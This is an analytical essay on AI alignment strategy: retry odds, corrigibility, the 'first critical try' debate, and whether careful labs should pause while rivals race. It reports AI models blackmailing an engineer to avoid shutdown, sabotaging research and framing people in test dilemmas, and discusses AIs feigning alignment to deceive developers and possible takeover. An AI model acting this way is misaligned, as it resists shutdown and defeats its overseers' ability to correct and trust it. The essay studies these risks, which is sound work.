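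A simple model shows how much depends on surviving the early mistakes. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, people survive with probability s and can try again. Let E be their chance of succeeding eventually. They succeed at once with probability p, or else fail, survive and start over with probability (1 − p)s, so

E = p + (1 − p)s × E, and therefore E = p / (1 − (1 − p)s).

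If p is 0.1, the chance of eventual success is 10% when no failure is survivable (s = 0), 53% when s = 0.9, and 92% when s = 0.99. Raising s therefore changes the likely outcome from extinction to success, even though the developers in this model never get better at their job.

Retries can't make up for a very small chance of success on each attempt, though. If p is one in 10^12, roughly the odds in Nesov's comparison with a 150-bit key, even s = 0.99 only raises the eventual chance to about one in 10^10. Developers would have to learn from their failures, which the formula doesn't include. The formula also assumes that s is constant, but s may well fall as systems get stronger, because people can expect to survive almost any failure of a weak AI but might not survive any failure of a very strong one.

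In the model, one success is also enough, but success with a weak AI doesn't make a strong one safe. If failures of the strong AI are never survivable, earlier attempts help only by raising p for the attempt at a strong AI. Homunq's stubbed toes are then useful only as far as their lessons carry over to that attempt.

### Can a near miss be corrected?

One line of research tries to raise s itself. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and does not resist or manipulate them. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building models whose overriding objective is to empower particular humans to guide, correct and control them. The hope is that a slightly flawed AI of this kind would still help its developers find the flaw. An AI that aimed at human values and slightly missed would have no such reason to accept repairs. If the proposal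 worked, a near miss would have some value, and Yudkowsky's second premise would fail.

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, still thought in November 2025 that corrigibility was the best target available, but he had lost confidence in important parts of the plan. He had earlier proposed a formula for the power that an AI should give people. It took how well things go when a person acts on their own values and subtracted how well they go in a baseline case. He then noticed that an AI could raise its score by making the baseline as terrible as possible. The AI would identify the baseline as the case where the person's values and actions matched, which they normally do in real life, so an AI maximizing this score would have had a reason to ruin the world. Harms discarded the formula, borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase about halting, melting and catching fire.

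His formula was formal but not precise in Yudkowsky's sense, and other researchers had read it without seeing the problem. Proving that an AI satisfied it would have proved the wrong thing.

Harms's second doubt applies more directly to near misses. He had pictured imperfect AIs as lying in a basin, where small corrections would move them toward full corrigibility. But two AIs that behave similarly may have very different designs, and the last step might require an almost entirely new system. He also expected the signs of a problem to disappear before the problem did. A mechanic who stops an engine's grinding noise can drive the car to find out whether the fault is gone too. With AGI, the test drive may be the catastrophe. Harms thought engineers could use a good theory of how minds work to decide what else to check, but that nobody has one yet. So corrigibility might make near misses survivable,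 but nobody can yet say how near they would have to be.

### The first critical try

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster, which made explicit the claim that Friendly AI must work the first time. By then most researchers spoke of "alignment", the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, rather than Friendly AI. He wrote that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI intelligent enough that it would kill everybody if misaligned. People can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from a big enough failure of a strong one.

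By this time he had dropped the demand for a proof. He would accept a powerful AGI that did some very large and useful engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He added that anybody who could get the risk below near-certainty could probably get it under 5% with slightly more effort. Nesov had said something similar about the design with a 1% chance. Both expected safety to come more or less all at once, when somebody understood the problem.

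He also did not say that the problem was unsolvable. He thought people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that really work. His example of a simple method was an activation function, a small component of a neural network. For decades most networks used sigmoid functions, which are complicated and fragile. Researchers needed years of trial and error to settle on a function that works much better and just returns its input or zero, whichever is larger. He thought alignment researchers would not have years for trial and error.

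The list also contains the reply that homunq never got. Developers can't train an AI by letting it do lethal things and marking them as mistakes, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behavior carries over to dangerous ones. Some problems may not appear at safe levels of intelligence, and others may come back after a patch. Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that acts more aligned than it is in order to deceive its developers. If one guesses that this problem arises about midway through the sequence of problems, then roughly half of them will first appear after AIs have begun to deceive. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the real problems.

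Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but he thought people could learn about it from experiments and failures before then, and he complained that Yudkowsky often conflated the two issues. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures to study, he wrote, and standards for understanding the inside of a network that they could not yet meet. He also denied that AIs would have to jump from low to high intelligence all at once, since developers can keep training them as their abilities gradually increase. He argued that researchers can study deception in advance like any other problem, and that solving it would let them go on to study the rest, though they would die if they failed.

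The complaint about sliding is not quite fair to *AGI Ruin*, which allows that weaker systems provide information. But Yudkowsky also concludes there that this information will be worth little, and Christiano is right that this needs separate support. Christiano's answer on deception is also incomplete. Solving deception early helps with the later problems only if they appear while the AI is still too weak to be lethal, and he gives no reason to expect that all of them will. He acknowledges that he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them.

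Engineers normally learn they are wrong when their products fail, but Christiano expected companies to be able to build valuable AI without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. He concluded that having only one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not that much harder for science. He also agreed that no current plan was likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification.

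Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, took the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish the time before an AI could kill everyone, when engineers can still test and repair it, from the time after, when their methods already have to work. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their thesis that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. This thesis allows for better techniques, as the imaginary textbook did, but it is much stronger than the claim that Friendly AI must work the first time, because it also rests on the assumption that the chance of success is low.

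A reviewer on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, called the thesis unproven and named three questions that the authors do not settle and perhaps can't: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anybody builds the first superhuman AI. The first question is about p in the formula, and the second is about s. The third is the question homunq raised, and it is the only one of the three on which there is now some evidence.

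### What carries over from weaker models

Developers have so far built AI roughly as homunq expected, as a series of models, and they have had setbacks. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AIs from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause and a cure. They concluded that most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, and what the model learned from it did not carry over well to settings where it could use tools and act for itself. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's worry, because the training had been good enough until the models moved into new conditions. In this case, though, people found the failure in a test, where it did no harm.

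In three kinds of test dilemma (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but the rate only fell to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. The researchers then tried training on conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This matched the best earlier result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader test of its behavior.

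Another drawback of training on dilemmas like those in the test was that it lowered the measured rate of misbehavior without improving the model's scores on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because developers become less able to detect misalignment while most of it remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it.

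These results support Christiano on one point. Experiments on weak models can show which methods generalize and which only hide the symptom, and the answer was not obvious beforehand. But the experiments mostly test whether good behavior carries over from one situation to another in models of similar ability, while the first-try claim is about whether it carries over to a much more capable AI. The researchers used their methods on every production model from Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale and that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

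Anthropic has to make this inference from old models to new ones whenever it assesses a new model. Its *Risk Report* (2026) uses the company's experience with earlier models as one argument that the current ones have no severe hidden misalignment. One limitation it lists is that dangerous abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale." If they did, experience with the earlier models would be a poor guide.

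Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right, people can survive today's failures mostly because today's models are weak, and this protection will shrink as models become more capable.

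## Should a careful project wait when its rivals will not?

A team that refuses to launch until it is sure may lose to a team that doesn't care. Yudkowsky says that people often responded to Friendly AI with this objection, and that he used to say such things himself. He suggests that AGI researchers can picture a headline announcing that somebody else got there first, and those with start-ups know that the money can run out, but killing everyone by their own mistake isn't real to them in the same way. He concedes that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. But even if he is right about their motives, they could still be right that they are losing the race.

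### Second place

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, understood Yudkowsky's plan as working out an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought this was risky because anyone who works on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. He also thought the work would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that worked on Friendliness first was unlikely to win. He later added that Yudkowsky's group was one of many, and was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If so, Legg wrote, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity, while somebody else concluded "then we're all doomed."

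Legg's alternative was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was probably the one that would matter. Most AI researchers he had talked to about safety thought the idea was nuts. If one of them was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would.

Yudkowsky rejected the division into two steps. He described Friendly AI research as AGI research with large parts of the solution space crossed out as unstable, and wrote that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI." He had already worked out a handful of basic problems that looked automatically fatal, and AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He told Legg that you have to "blank" your rivals and the clock "completely out of your mind" to see what the problem demands. He thought a person could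 in theory attend to both the problem and the competition, but that in practice nobody would.

This may be good advice about how to do research, but it doesn't settle when to launch, and rivals clearly matter to that decision. Carl Shulman put the point more carefully, writing that it is "not wrong" to cut back on some precautions because a more reckless competitor might otherwise win, but that the argument goes wrong when people use it in a biased way. Somebody who already wants to go ahead can easily overrate his own care and everyone else's recklessness. That is a reason to distrust the argument when it is convenient, though it will sometimes be correct.

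### When to stop researching

A commenter called Yvain argued that an AI built today by somebody who had studied Friendliness, even incompletely, would be more likely to be Friendly than one built by a competitor who had never considered it. The careful researcher should therefore keep doing research until the last moment when he is confident he can still beat his competitors. Yvain wrote that the question is how much research is enough that going full speed ahead has a better expected result than continuing the research.

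To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a rival's AI has a 1% chance of being safe and yours has a 2% chance if you launch today. Should you wait a year if doing so gives the rival a 50% chance of launching first?

- If the year's research raises your own figure to 10%, waiting gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. That beats 2%, so you should wait.
- If it raises your figure only to 2.5%, waiting gives 0.5 × 2.5% + 0.5 × 1% = 1.75%, and you should launch now.

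More generally, let q be your chance of a safe AI today, q′ your chance after waiting, k the rival's chance, and r the probability that the rival launches first if you wait. Waiting is better when

(1 − r)(q′ − q) > r(q − k).

The left side is the gain from a safer AI if you still get to launch it. The right side is everyone's loss if the rival launches instead. In the example, waiting is better if a year's work raises your figure above 3%. If the rival were 90% likely to launch first, the work would have to raise it above 11%.

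If your AI is no safer than the rival's, the right side is zero and any improvement is worth waiting for. Vladimir Nesov had made this point to Legg, writing that getting somewhere faster makes no sense unless you know that the plan leads to a good outcome, and that beating other projects matters only when you can provide something better than they would.

Yvain concluded from the rule that Yudkowsky must have a lot of contempt for his competitors. Yudkowsky had been researching for years and seemed to have no plans to stop until he was absolutely satisfied, and Yvain reasoned that any competitors who were Yudkowsky's intellectual equals would beat him. Yvain didn't claim to know whether the contempt was deserved.

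Yudkowsky more or less accepted this. Judging by his past selves, he thought Eliezer2000 was about as clever and well informed as a person can be while still rushing into unfriendly AI, and the Eliezer of early 2002 was about as capable as a person can be before he gives up on imprecise approaches to Friendly AI. Neither stayed that way for long. He expected people who hurried to waste a lot of time on vague, inefficient methods, and he expected anyone able enough to succeed to notice the danger and slow down. He wrote that there was an "upper bound on how smart you can be" and still make the mistake of rushing ahead, and he called this "the last thread on which our doom now hangs."

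In terms of the formula, Yudkowsky was saying that r is small, and his evidence was mostly his own case. William_Quixote, a later commenter, thought the argument was less reassuring than it seemed, because intelligent people can have different values and some are more willing to risk other people's lives. His example was oil executives, who seem very good at achieving their goals and also more likely than most people to put third parties at risk. A decent person can also work for an institution that presses him to serve its values instead of his own. William_Quixote had heard that some Manhattan Project physicists were not certain that the nuclear reaction would ever stop, though he admitted he had no source.

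Legg is a better example than either. In 2008 he already took seriously the idea that the first superintelligent machine might kill everyone, and he later co-founded a company to build AGI. He thought somebody would build the machine anyway and that a careful builder could improve the odds. Yudkowsky's upper bound applies only to people who don't understand the risk, so it gives no protection from those who understand it and reason as Yvain did.

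### Ten more bits

Nesov's defense of waiting applies however clever the rivals are. He accepted Yvain's kind of comparison in principle. If doom were otherwise 99.9% likely and you had a plan that you knew had a 1% chance of success, he wrote, you should use it, even if it involved clusters of superintelligent lobsters. But he denied that anybody could reach 1% by adding safety measures to an AGI design at the last minute.

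Yudkowsky makes this point with his comparison to a 150-bit key. Knowing 110 bits instead of 100 raises the chance of guessing the key about a thousandfold, from 2^−50 to 2^−40, but that is still only about one in a trillion.

Suppose you have 110 bits, a rival is 99% likely to launch before you can find the rest, and the rival's AI is certain to kill everyone. Launching now gives everyone one chance in a trillion of surviving, while carrying on raises that to one in a hundred, about ten billion times better. With numbers like these, Yvain's own rule leads to Yudkowsky's recommendation, which is to keep working on the problem as if the rivals weren't there.

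So Yvain and Nesov could agree on the rule and still disagree about what to do. The decision depends on whether partial work on safety gives a real chance of survival. If each year of research adds a few percentage points, a careful team should eventually launch an imperfect AI to forestall a worse one. If the chance stays near zero until somebody understands the problem, and then jumps to something like 99%, the team should never launch an imperfect AI. Being the best of several projects that would all fail doesn't help, which is what Yudkowsky meant by not being graded on a curve.

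Legg accused Nesov of repeating slogans, and pointed out that total commitment to Friendly AI theory won't save anyone either if somebody else launches the first AGI. He asked for a concrete case where one wouldn't want to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible. Nesov answered that he had no objection if this meant delaying the launch and working on the design until somebody understood why it was safe. But a team that agreed to this would no longer be in the race. If the safety researchers got only a month and ended it without a workable plan, Nesov saw no reason to say they were maximizing safety.

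I think Legg's plan would work even on Nesov's assumptions, provided that the leading team was willing to stop. Neither of them offered much evidence about how the chance of success grows with effort. Nesov said the target was small because human morality is complex. That complexity makes a complete solution hard, but it doesn't show that a partial one is worthless.

### From doing the work to asking for a halt

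The same disagreement came up five years later, when Yudkowsky and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, discussed MIRI's strategy with three outsiders on 27 October 2013 (MIRI, 2014). The outsiders were Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford.

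In the transcript that MIRI released, Yudkowsky says that civilization doesn't seem to be handling the problem on its own, "so our mission: just go do it." He says the AI wouldn't necessarily have to come out of "MIRI's basement", but it would have to come from a project that had cared about safety from the ground up, far more than any existing project did. One way to carry out Legg's plan would have been to approach an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and give it results that would make its AI safe, but Yudkowsky had never had much hope of doing this.

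Steinhardt thought it was more a matter of degree, in that the more safety research people had done in advance, the later a project could add safety. Yudkowsky doubted there was much middle ground. If you could get a big, complex system to a 90% guarantee, he said, you could very probably push it to 99.99999% with a little more effort. Karnofsky thought many of the hard problems would be easier to solve later, with better AI tools to help. This is close to Legg's complaint about theorizing without a design. Yudkowsky replied that there might be no time left by then.

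A worldwide stop came up only in passing. Muehlhauser mentioned that many other approaches would be open if somebody could convince the whole world to stop and build AI in the safest, slowest way. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety and do something useful, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

Ten years later MIRI made this passing thought its main goal. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, posted to LessWrong in January 2024, announced the change and links to "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop frontier development "for a very long time". It kept some technical research but made public communication and policy its top priority.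 In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research, an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely".

MIRI now wanted governments to hold everyone to the rule Yudkowsky had set for himself in the 2008 post, which was not to proceed until he knew it was safe. This was a big change for him from 1999, when he wanted his supporters to be ready to evade regulation.

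If everybody observed a halt, r would be zero. Waiting would no longer risk losing to somebody worse, so both Yvain and Nesov would have reason to prefer it, though they would still disagree about how long it should last. If safety improves gradually, even a short halt is worth something, but if Nesov is right, a halt is worth little unless it lasts until somebody has solved the problem. The formula leaves out the benefits of AI that people would have to go without, and the possibility that somebody cheats. One reader of MIRI's update asked how to divide effort between pushing for a halt and speeding up the enhancement of human intelligence, which is one way to use the extra time. Yudkowsky was already offering ideas for such enhancement in December 2002.

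### Six weeks

Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

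Amodei instead announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

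A commenter called RogerDearnaley defended this policy with what amounts to Yvain's rule. He assumed that things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds AI quickly, and only 60% if somebody else does. He argued that stopping alone is therefore a bad bet, and that the best speed is neither too fast nor slower than everyone else. Given his numbers, the formula supports him. If waiting carried a 50% chance that a rival launched first, it would have to make Anthropic's AI perfectly safe to break even. If it carried only a 10% chance, raising the 80% to a little over 82% would be enough. A company that believed these figures would accept short delays and refuse long ones, unless its rivals stopped too. Yudkowsky would reject the 80%, and replacing it with Nesov's figures leads to the opposite conclusion under the same formula.

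Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

Even a real delay may not change much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled its effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The delay affects one training run, while research continues. The group thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic also wanted the time to improve its security and alignment, and the model doesn't estimate how much safer the result will be.

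Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that from January 2027 companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable. They estimate that this could delay the intelligence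 explosion by about a year. They think even a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable. These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei as proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading the second essay. He thinks the driver needs to stop. Slowing down helps if the driver can learn to see the edge in time, and Amodei is betting that AI developers can learn to recognize the danger in time.

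Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research "as slowly as possible without losing to China". This fallback is the same as Yvain's rule, but for countries instead of companies.
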